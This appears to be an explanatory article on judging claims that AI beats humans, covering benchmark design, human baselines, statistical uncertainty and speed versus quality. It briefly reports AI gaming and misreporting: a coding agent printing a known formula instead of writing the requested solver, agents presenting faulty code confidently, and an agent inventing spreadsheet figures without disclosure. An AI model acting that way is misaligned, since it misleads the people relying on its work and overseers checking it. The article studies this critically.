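# Judging an AI's claim to be better than humans when it wins only on narrow tasks

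## What a claim to be better than humans asserts

A claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is "better than humans" compares the system's results with those of people, usually on a test built for the purpose. Chess programs earned the description in the 1990s. Since then, companies, researchers and journalists have applied it to systems that read X-rays, write software and answer exam questions, and a chatbot may apply it to itself if a user asks. The wording changes little, but the evidence ranges from decades of games to a single run over a few dozen tasks. To judge the claim, a reader has to find out what the system does better, which people it was compared with, what measure and conditions were used, and who is making the claim.

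Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for computing a score, which lets people compare systems. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. People mainly care about the capability they take the score to show, meaning an underlying ability such as legal reasoning. The tested domain is the kinds of tasks and conditions the test was drawn from, and the target domain is the kinds in which someone wants to rely on the system. If a hospital reads about a model's exam results, the exam questions are the tested domain and the hospital's patients are the target domain.

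### Chess engines

Chess engines, programs that choose moves, are clearly better than any human, including the world champion, at winning chess games. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997, people could still object to the conditions, because IBM's team could study Kasparov's published games while he had none of the machine's recent ones. Engines' lead over humans has since grown so large that such objections no longer matter.

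The usual measure of chess strength is the Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. The gap d between two ratings gives the stronger side's expected share of the points, E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw worth half a point. The best human players are rated a little above 2,800 and the best engines around 3,700. A gap of 850 points gives an E of about 0.993, or about 99 points from a hundred games. The exact figure is uncertain because engines earn their ratings against other engines, not people. Anyone can check that engines are stronger by running one on a phone.

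The claim that a chess engine is better than humans applies only to chess. An engine such as Stockfish takes in a position and outputs a move and an estimate of which side stands better. It cannot take in a patient's symptoms, so its rating is no evidence about medicine. Nobody makes that mistake with chess engines, but it is much easier to make with a language model, because the same program that wins a programming test will also give a fluent answer to a question about a rash.

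### Two recent claims

A claim taken from a headline gives less information on the same questions. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. The system started each run with a working program and had up to 12 hours to edit or replace it, using development data to guide its changes. Hidden test cases determined the final score, and the system won a task if it scored higher than the expert solution.

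So each task compared the AI with a program an expert had written, not with an expert working under the same time limit. EconoTimes does not report who the experts were or how long they had. It also names no paper, institution or authors for the test, so we can't tell who is making the claim. The figure is worth following up, but it is too poorly sourced to base a decision on.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026) backs a similar claim with a benchmark of six tasks in which AI agents, models that use tools and act over many steps, try to build parts of AI systems. Opus 5.5 ran inside Claude Code, its harness (the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory, prompts and retries). On the same hardware, it beat the human-built reference on five tasks and roughly matched it on the sixth, scoring 0.533 against the reference's 0.539. The "human" here is again software that people built.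 Opus 5.5's raw scores also left substantial room for improvement on all six tasks, so beating the reference doesn't mean doing the job as well as possible.

### Four meanings of "better"

Reports like these use one word for four different findings:

- Faster or cheaper. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), one tester finished a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day, where an engineering team would have needed weeks. That is a claim about time. It leaves open whether the code was any better than the team's would have been.
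- Higher average quality. An average can hide a lot. If people score 70 on each of ten tasks, and an AI scores 90 on seven of them and 40 on the other three, the AI wins by 75 to 70. Anyone whose work consists of those three tasks should still hire a person.
- Better than the best human. Chess engines meet this standard. A win over one expert's program does not, because a stronger expert may exist.
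- Better on every task. On the reported figures Opus 5.5 fell short of this 14 times in 100. Even chess engines have long misjudged some "fortresses", positions in which the weaker side has a defence that nobody can break.

The headline result can also depend on how large a lead counts as better. *NatureBench* compares coding agents with the best results published in 90 papers from the Nature family of journals. It measures the relative gap g = dir × (m − m_sota) / |m_sota|, where m is the agent's result, m_sota is the published one, and dir is a sign that makes g positive for an improvement, whether the task rewards high or low numbers. If every g of zero or more counts, the best agent matched or beat the published result on 47.8% of tasks. If g must be above 0.1, a gain of more than a tenth, the best figure drops to 17.8%. The 86-of-100 result falls less when a larger lead is required,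 since Claude led by more than five points on 72 of the tasks.

### Narrow and broad superiority

Narrow superiority means doing better than a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks. Broad superiority means doing better than people across most of the tasks in a field or job, including untested ones. A well-run benchmark can establish narrow superiority directly, but it can provide only partial evidence of broad superiority.

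Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew up a grid in *Levels of AGI* (2023) that keeps the two apart. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for a system about as versatile as a person.) One axis is performance against skilled adults. The other is generality: "narrow" covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Some of their placements from 2023 were these:

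| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None yet |

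The grid's layout is still useful, though the language models in its right-hand column are long out of date. A system moves down the grid as its performance improves, and across only when it succeeds at more kinds of task. Stockfish could therefore gain another 500 rating points and still be in the narrow column with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, distinguished skill from intelligence. He defined skill as how well a system does at a given task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, allowing for the knowledge it started with and the practice it has had. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task, so a high score alone is weak evidence of how the system would handle something unfamiliar. A buyer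 who needs only that fixed task can reasonably ignore the distinction, but it matters when the target domain differs from the tested one.

Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, to be hard to prepare for, but skill and intelligence are still difficult to separate there. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, up from the previous record of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize, which runs the test, credited stronger reasoning. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, the model improved far less over the older Opus 4.8, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with the model having been trained on that genre of puzzle, though Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

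### Six links from a score to reliance

Someone who reads about a high score and then trusts the system with a real decision has accepted six statements, perhaps without noticing:

1. The AI scored higher than the human baseline.
2. The comparison was fair.
3. The gain is in quality, and not only in speed or cost.
4. The score reflects the capability that the claim names.
5. The capability carries over, so that success on the tested tasks comes with success on different, untested ones.
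6. People may rely on the system's judgement in the target domain, which means acting on its output without independently redoing the work.

Each statement can be false when all the earlier ones are true.

The first is uncertain when it rests on a single run, because the lead may be luck. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), 16 coding agents tried to make programs run faster, with one run on each of 32 tasks. Opus 5.5 finished 10.2 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, with a statistical interval of 0.1 to 18.2 points. Among the agents ranked below those two, the data show no clear difference between any two adjacent agents. The systems in the 86-of-100 report also had one try per task. Fourteen of Claude's wins there were by five points or less, and a second run could plausibly turn some of them into losses.

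Even if an AI's lead is real, the people it beat may have had a different goal. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its makers delete the code behind a published paper's main contribution and ask an agent to write a better version within five hours. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of 48 tasks. Researchers who publish code often stop improving it once it supports the paper's argument, whereas the agent had an explicit target to beat. The agent's code did score higher on those 28 tasks, but it is unclear whether the researchers would have lost if they had worked towards the same target.

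A fair win can also be a win on speed alone. The score in *Accelerate Bench* rewards fast programs, and it ranks agents differently than a count of correct programs would. GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on all 32 tasks and scored 37.9%, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was correct on 28 and scored 42.5%. A reader who took the score for general quality would pick the agent that failed four tasks. These figures compare agents with each other, but a contest against human programmers scored the same way would have the same weakness.

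The fourth link concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capability it is said to measure. *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (Linghu and Wang, 2026) examines tasks that ask for a program to solve an equation numerically. In many such tests, the task's data determine the exact solution, so an agent can work out the formula and print it without writing a solver. An agent running the older model GPT-5.2 passed 80% of 1,450 runs, and about one in ten of those passes used this shortcut. Those answers were correct but gave no evidence of skill at numerical solving, the capability under test. When the prompt forbade the shortcut, every pass came from a real numerical solution, so the fault lay partly in the test and was easy to fix.

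An AI's success on one task may not carry over even to very similar ones. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, agents can see some cases while they work but are graded on hidden ones. Every model would have scored higher on the visible cases, though some of the hidden cases differ by design. The gaps are wider between different tasks within a single occupation. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's own estimates that, in its research work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the software that serves finished models to users. Opus 5.5 has beaten human-built code, but its pass rate on *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a set of 56 end-to-end physics research tasks, was only 27.4%, the highest of any model tested. This doesn't show that physicists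 would do better, but it does show that a win on coding tasks is weak evidence about research as a whole.

An AI can do excellent work and still be a poor judge of that work. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes OpenAI case studies in which agents rewrote scientific programs. The rewritten version of BamSurgeon, a genetics tool, ran its main computing step 98.6 times faster than the original and was more accurate on the reported measures. Yet across the case studies, the agents could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and they often presented faulty code with full confidence. Someone who relied on their judgement would not have known which results to check.

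Anthropic makes a similar distinction about its own model, Opus 5.5. The model beat most of the human-built references in *Singularity-Bench*, whose tasks are pieces of AI research, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". A developer may prefer a low estimate in a risk assessment because a high one could bring stricter safeguards, but Anthropic reports that external testing produced consistent findings.

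## Checking the human side of the comparison

A human baseline is a measurement, and researchers can get it wrong. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew up a checklist from earlier work on measurement theory and AI evaluation, then used it to review 115 human baselines. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable comparisons, although people often use these comparisons to call models "super-human". A poor baseline makes it unclear how large an AI's lead is, and sometimes whether it has one, but does not show that the AI is worse than people.

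To check a human baseline, a reader needs to know who the people were, how many took part, and how the researchers recruited and paid them. The reader also needs to know what tools and how much time they had, whether they worked on the same items as the AI, and whether the researchers scored both by the same rule.

### Who took part, and how many

"Human" can mean members of the public, people who do the work for a living, or the best in the world. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive capabilities, has separate groups of 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers, so a reader can see which group a model beat. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks models to predict the results of scientific experiments, compares them with experts, 74.4% of whom held doctorates. The researchers matched each expert to questions in their own subfield, so that a chemist answering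 biology questions would not count as an expert.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing and interpreting experiments, set a stricter standard. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks, had at least two attempt each task, and took the best attempt as the baseline. If two experts each have an independent 50% chance of solving a task, at least one of them will succeed 75% of the time. An AI that solves 65% of such tasks would beat the typical expert but lose to the baseline, so a loss on this kind of test doesn't show that the average expert is better than the AI.

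Small groups give uncertain averages. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average of 12 people extends roughly 10 points either way. With 400 people, the margin shrinks to about 1.5 points.

A large number of attempts does not make up for a small number of people. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning, uses 733 human attempts. The researchers could not say how many people made them, because their two sets of records had no shared identifier. They had 31 participation records, some of which may belong to the same person. They also recruited through their professional networks, so the participants were probably much like them. Such a sample may be fine for timing technical tasks, but it would be weak evidence for a claim about people in general.

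### Pay, tools and time

Participants who are paid little or have no reason to try hard may score below their ability. *AwarenessBench* paid participants $70 for up to five hours' work if their answers passed quality checks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) paid £15 an hour and included simple questions to catch people who weren't paying attention. It dropped four of 424 participants for failing them.

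*AwarenessBench* let participants use pen and paper, calculators and dictionaries, but not search engines or chatbots. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* allowed the internet and AI tools as long as participants did not rely on AI alone. The second study's human scores are therefore weak evidence of what people can do unaided, though they may be the more useful comparison for an employer whose staff already use AI.

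*TasteVal* controls more carefully which parts of the work AI may do. People and AI systems had the same time and computing budgets, and the same AI model wrote the code for both. The human participants could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, the skills being tested. They also spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field before they started. Experts without this preparation would have been easier to beat.

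### The same items and the same scoring

Tests of language understanding show what can happen when researchers neglect these checks. SuperGLUE is a set of ten English-language tasks with a human score for each, and by 2023 specialised AI systems were ahead on six of them. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced where the human scores came from. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

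"What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?" found that people and systems had taken different tests on almost every task. The systems answered all the questions, while people answered a sample, often of only 100. On one task of yes-or-no reading questions, people scored 89.0% on 3% of the test, and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4% on all of it. For a score near 89% on 100 questions, the sampling error is about six points either way, so the system's 3.4-point lead could have come from the choice of questions.

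The scoring rules varied too. On most SuperGLUE tasks, researchers took a majority vote among several people, but on one they averaged individual scores. For SQuAD1.1, a separate reading test, they compared one worker's answer with those of the others, which Tedeschi and colleagues thought probably understated human performance. Where researchers disclosed pay, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. The answer keys also contained errors. A system can learn patterns in the training data that lead it to the answer marked correct on a faulty question, while a person who reads the question carefully may lose the point.

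The scores could not support a claim that either people or the systems were better. Some of the choices favoured people, since a majority vote can correct one person's mistake.

Reporting has improved since then, at least in places. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, and what qualifications and resources they had. Developers must also report differences between the human and AI tests, and should explain why if they have no human baseline. *SciPredict* and *AwarenessBench* give much of this information about their own participants, but *Think Fast* does not state how many people took part.

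### Six human scores for one benchmark

The choice of statistic can decide whether the AI or the humans come out ahead, even when the human group is large and well described. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people in person, in 90-minute sessions, and found no clear link between participants' scores and their occupation or technical experience.

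Readers usually see a human score of 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page explains that this means at least two people solved each task, not that anyone solved all of them. The average participant did far worse, scoring 60% according to Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* page. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, estimates the average on the semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize uses to rank AI systems. About 4.8 of the nine or ten people who usually tried each task solved it, which gives 53% or a little less.

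| Human score | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved | ARC Prize |
| 75% | Successful attempts, aggregated by task | Chollet and colleagues |
| 66% | Successful attempts at individual test grids, pooled | Chollet and colleagues |
| 62% | The same for all candidate puzzles, including rejected ones | Chollet and colleagues |
| 60% | Average human score | Epoch AI |
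| About 53% | Estimated average on the semi-private tasks | *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4, which has since been superseded, scored 73.3% on ARC-AGI-2. That is lower than two of the human scores, 100% and 75%, and higher than the other four. The 53% estimate is probably the best one for comparing the model with an average person, because it covers the tasks used to rank the models.

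The 100% figure is also a poor measure of how hard the tasks are for most people. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, a task qualified if two people solved it within two attempts. If nine people try a task that only one person in nine can solve, the chance that at least two succeed is 1 − (8/9)⁹ − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸, or about 26%. Some tasks that most people can't solve could therefore have qualified.

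On the other hand, the averages may understate what people can do. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, so, as the forum post notes, they could earn the most by skipping the hard ones. The researchers counted any view of a task longer than five seconds as an attempt. A participant who looked at a task for ten seconds and moved on would have lowered the human score.

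### Beginners and record holders at Atari

An older dispute about video games turned on the choice between beginners and champions. From the mid-2010s, researchers trained AI programs to play dozens of Atari games and reported each result as a "human-normalised" score:

normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

A program that plays no better than chance scores 0%, and one that matches the human scores 100%. Rainbow, a leading program of the time, had a median score of about 200%, which is less impressive than it sounds because the human in most papers was closer to a beginner than a champion.

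*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) replaces the usual human scores with world records. Against those records, Rainbow's median score fell to 4.2%, and Rainbow beat the record in only two of 58 games. The same play can get a high percentage against a beginner and a low one against a record, because each percentage compares the program's points above random play with the human's. In an invented game where random play scores 100 points, a beginner 1,100 and the record holder 44,100, a program with 2,100 points gets 200% against the beginner and about 4.5% against the record.

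The record holders had an advantage because they had played for hours, while researchers usually stopped a program after 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules and compared its scores with and without the limit. The median score rose only from 2.61% to 2.83% without it, so the time limit explains little of the gap between Rainbow and the record holders. Rainbow was better than a beginner at many games, but researchers who called it superhuman without naming the baseline invited readers to think it was better than everyone.

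### GPT-5.4's lead on OSWorld

Some reported leads are too small to show that an AI beat even the people in the baseline. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4, it reported a score of 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". The benchmark tests whether an AI can operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, with tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting.

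The human figure comes from *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which computer science students attempted all 369 tasks. The students had basic computer skills but had never used the software. They succeeded on 72.36% of the tasks, or 267, and half of the tasks took them less than about two minutes. Regular users of the software might well have done better.

The 2.6-point lead is also small for a test of this size. If the two scores come from independent samples of n tasks, the standard error of the difference is

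SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ is the AI's success rate and p₂ the human one. With p₁ = 0.750, p₂ = 0.724 and n = 369, the standard error is about 3.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −4 to +9 points. The data are compatible with GPT-5.4 being somewhat worse than the students, about as good, or clearly better. At these success rates, a 2.6-point lead would need around 2,200 tasks before the interval excluded zero.

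XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page lets developers leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, but using the remaining 361 barely changes the result. The interval also doesn't account for the fact that other students, or another run of the model, might have scored differently.

The calculation treats the tasks as two separate samples, though people and AI were supposed to face the same ones. A paired analysis uses that fact by comparing them task by task. Tasks that both solve, or both fail, tell us nothing about which is better, so most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks on which they disagree. If b is the share that only the AI solves and c the share that only people solve, the standard error is

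SE = √[(b + c − (b − c)²)/n]

Suppose GPT-5.4 alone solved 10% of the tasks and the students alone solved 7.4%. The lead is still 2.6 points, but the standard error drops to about 2.2 points and the interval narrows to between −1.6 and +6.8. Pairing helps because hard tasks tend to be hard for both sides, and that shared difficulty cancels out. Even so, with a 2.6-point lead, the interval would exclude zero only if fewer than about 7% of tasks were solved by just one side.

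Nobody can run that analysis properly on the published figures, because the test changed between the two measurements. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the benchmark's maintainers dealt with more than 300 reported problems, mostly by changing the scoring programs and sometimes by rewriting instructions. Some of the old programs had rejected correct solutions. In one task, for example, the solver had to double-space two paragraphs, and the spacing of the blank line between them should not have affected the score. The maintainers carried over the human score of about 72% from the original study, so it still leaves out points that students lost to faulty scoring, while GPT-5.4 benefited from the repairs. It's hard to tell how much this matters without testing people again on the current version.

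The statistical doubt matters less for newer systems. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that the leading agents scored above 85% on OSWorld-Verified by July 2026. The same independent-samples calculation gives a lead of 12.6 points, with an interval of roughly 7 to 18, so chance in the choice of tasks no longer plausibly explains the lead. But the human baseline still comes from students new to the software, and most of the tasks are short. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and *Desktop-Delta Bench* reports that the best agent fully completed 20.6% of them.

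### When scores approach 100%

The human baseline matters even when an AI scores so high that no person could do much better, because it determines whether the AI has a lead and how large it is. An AI that scores 98% has a large lead over people who score 60%, but if people also score 98%, it has no lead and the test was too easy to separate them.

A model can score higher than one group of people and lower than another on the same benchmark. OpenAI reports 94.5% for GPT-5.4 Pro on ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. Two individuals scored 97% and 98% on the private version of that test, while crowd workers in a larger study averaged 64% on the public version. GPT-5.4 Pro was about 30 points ahead of the crowd workers and slightly behind both individuals. These gaps are approximate because the versions differ in difficulty, but a reader who saw only the 94.5% couldn't tell whether the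 model was ahead of most people or behind them.

A benchmark's makers may also base a score of 100% on human performance. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests on 458 members of the public, who had to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The score depends partly on how few actions a player needs. ARC Prize originally compared each player with the second-best person on each level, but one lucky run could set an unreasonably hard standard, so it switched to the median person. An AI now gets 100% if it beats every level at least as efficiently as the median person.

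ARC Prize also describes the puzzles as "100% solvable by humans", which again means at least two people solved each one. On the 25 public puzzles, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. An AI that scored 100% would therefore do much better than the typical participant.

### Adults in general or experts

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proposes a common baseline for broad mental abilities such as memory, reasoning and attention. The researchers would test a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. They would give people and AI the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools, then report the percentage of people whom the AI outperforms on each ability.

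This design suits a claim about adults in general. An AI above the median on reasoning has outscored at least half the sample on the reasoning tasks, and a reader can see how it compares with the rest. Existing baselines of the public are less representative. ARC Prize, for example, ran its ARC-AGI-3 sessions in San Francisco and did not select participants to match the adult population. The proposed sample has limits too, since it excludes adults with less schooling. Burnell and colleagues warn that even a representative sample is unlikely to contain the full range of human ability, so an AI at the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny.

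A general sample of adults is a poor comparison group for specialised work. Most adults would do badly on a test of tax law, so an AI could outscore 99% of them and still be worse than an ordinary tax adviser. Percentiles are easy to misread because they depend on the comparison group. The 2023 *Levels of AGI* grid ranks systems against skilled adults, so its 90th percentile is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile of adults in general.

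A claim that an AI is better than professionals needs a comparison with people who do that work. GDPval, for instance, compares AI output with that of industry professionals, and a claim about diagnosis needs a comparison with physicians. The experts should have their normal tools and enough time to do the job. Even then, a win shows only that the AI is better than similar experts at the tasks tested.

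## Separating speed and cost from quality

Even when an AI is compared with the right people, it can win on speed, cost or quality, and each needs its own measurement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that the company's finance team used Codex, its coding agent, to review 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks sooner than the year before. The announcement gives no error rate for either year, so readers can't tell whether the faster review was as accurate.

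Faster output can also cost more. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, developers can get up to twice the speed from Astra, the company's current flagship model, by paying twice the price. The same page reports both speed and quality on OSWorld 2.0. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Astra did better on both measures, though OpenAI simulated the times.

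### How GDPval measures quality

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measures quality by having professionals judge which of two pieces of work is better. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task requires a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file, and takes an expert about seven hours on average.

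The published results cover 220 of these tasks. Graders from the relevant occupation compared unlabeled work by the AI and a human expert, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers collected three outputs per task from each model and had three people grade each output. The graders could sometimes guess who had done the work, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a single verdict is a noisy measure of quality.

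In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The test is OpenAI's own, so it is somewhat reassuring that a rival's model came first. Scores then rose quickly. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses a figure of 70.9% in December, and by April 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The 84.9% appears to be the latest GDPval score against professionals that OpenAI has published. In July 2026, OpenAI published Elo ratings for GPT-5.6 on a different version of the test, but those ratings compare models only with each other. OpenAI's launch page for Astra has no GDPval score.

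A score of 84.9% means that graders preferred the professional's work in 15.1% of comparisons. It doesn't show how often they preferred the AI's, because ties count in the AI's favour. Even so, it is good evidence of narrow superiority or something close to it. The score measures only quality, since a slow model would get the same score as a fast one.

The tasks are easier than most office work in that each request includes the full context and the AI submits its work without discussion. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, largely because it had trouble working out what context it needed.

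### What remains of a 100-fold speed-up

GDPval is also the source of a claim that AI does professional work about 100 times faster than experts. The researchers divided the time an expert needs, which averaged 404 minutes across the 220 tasks, by the time a model takes to produce an output. By this measure, GPT-5 was 90 times faster and some older models were well over 100 times faster. The ratio doesn't account for the quality of the output or the time someone needs to check it.

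Patwardhan and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which assumes that an expert reviews the AI's output and does the task from scratch if the output isn't good enough. Reviewing took 109 minutes on average. They also estimated the time for an expert who keeps asking the model for new versions.

| Model | Win rate | Raw speed-up | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
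| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A figure below 1 means the expert would have finished sooner without the AI. GPT-4o has the largest raw speed-up in the table but is the only model that slows the expert down. Cost savings also shrink. GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than an expert before review and 1.18 times cheaper after one try with review and repairs.

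A short calculation shows why so little of the speed-up remains. Let a be the AI's time, r the time a person needs to review the output, p the chance that the output is good enough, and H the time the person needs to do the task alone. The person always spends r on the review. With probability 1 − p the output fails, and the person then spends H as well. The expected time is

E = a + r + (1 − p)H

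Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours. The AI attempts it in three minutes (0.05 hours), the expert reviews the result in 1.8 hours, and half the time the AI fails and the expert has to do the task anyway. The expected time is then 0.05 + 1.8 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.35 hours. The AI alone is 140 times as fast as the expert, but using it makes the expert only 1.3 times as fast as before.

The AI saves time only if E is less than H, which means p must be greater than (a + r)/H. With these numbers, the break-even success rate is 1.85/7, or about 26%, and GPT-4o's win rate was less than half that.

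Making the AI faster would hardly help. If it answered instantly, E would fall from 5.35 to 5.30 hours. A higher success rate would help much more. If p were GPT-5.5's 84.9%, counting ties as good enough, E would be about 2.9 hours and the gain 2.4-fold. But even an AI that never failed would give a gain of only 3.8-fold, because the expert would still spend 1.8 hours on each review. For a larger gain, the expert would have to review faster or find a safe way to review less.

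The calculation is biased against the AI in some ways. In it, the expert starts again after every failure, but other experts rated roughly half of GPT-5's losing outputs "acceptable but subpar". Many of those would need little or no editing. The calculation also leaves out the time spent checking the human expert's work, though many offices routinely check it.

In other ways it is too favorable to the AI. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing outputs were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. One such mistake could outweigh many hours saved.

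The most important weakness is that the formula holds only if the reviewer catches every bad output. Suppose the reviewer misses a share m of them. The expert then redoes less work, and the expected time becomes

E = a + r + (1 − p)(1 − m)H

If m is 20%, the expected time in the example drops from 5.35 hours to 4.65, and the gain rises from 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold, but one in ten finished products is now bad. Anyone who measures only hours will record careless reviewing as an improvement in productivity. If nobody reviews anything, the expert gets the full 140-fold speed-up, and half the work is bad.

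### Agents and freelancers on the same tasks

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded people and AI agents doing the same work. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They gave the tasks to four agent setups: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and a program called OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Automatic checks scored the results, with credit for intermediate steps.

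On tasks that both sides completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands, the only agent program with cost estimates, cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude, which is 96.2% and 90.4% less than the freelancers charged.

The agents' success rates, however, were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. The time comparison leaves out the tasks that the agents failed, so although it fairly measures how fast they are when they succeed, it is a poor guide to how much time an employer would save. The costs are per attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds. An employer who pays $2.39 for Claude's attempt has $22.40 of the freelancer's fee left for checking and repairs, which may or may not be enough.

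Some of the failures were also hard to spot. In one task, workers had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. An agent that couldn't read the pictures made up plausible numbers and handed in the spreadsheet without saying so. A reviewer could catch this only by comparing the numbers with the bills, which is a large part of the original job. Fabrication therefore increases r if the reviewer is careful and m otherwise.

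About a quarter of the freelancers' recorded sessions involved AI tools. Wang and colleagues found that freelancers who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none. Those who handed it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. The difference fits the formula, since someone who checks a single step has less to review and redo. But the evidence is limited, because the reported shares work out to about nine freelancers who used AI for single steps and three who handed over the whole task. The researchers also suspect that the second group knew less about the work to begin with.

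The agents in this study are now old, and the rise in GDPval scores suggests that newer ones would do better. The study's method is more useful than the size of the gap it found, because it measured time, cost and success on the same tasks, and someone could repeat it with current agents.

### From faster coding to finished software

Software offers the most evidence on what happens when people use AI in their normal work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in early 2025. According to the summary reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects where they had worked for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

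In one trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. Even after finishing, they thought AI had reduced their time by 20%, as the programmer Simon Willison points out, so someone who had only asked them would have reported a speed-up. Domenic, one of the participants, gives a 95% confidence interval for the slowdown of roughly 2% to 40%. The trial is therefore much better evidence against a large speed-up among these developers than for a slowdown of exactly 19%. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, which left less for the AI to add.

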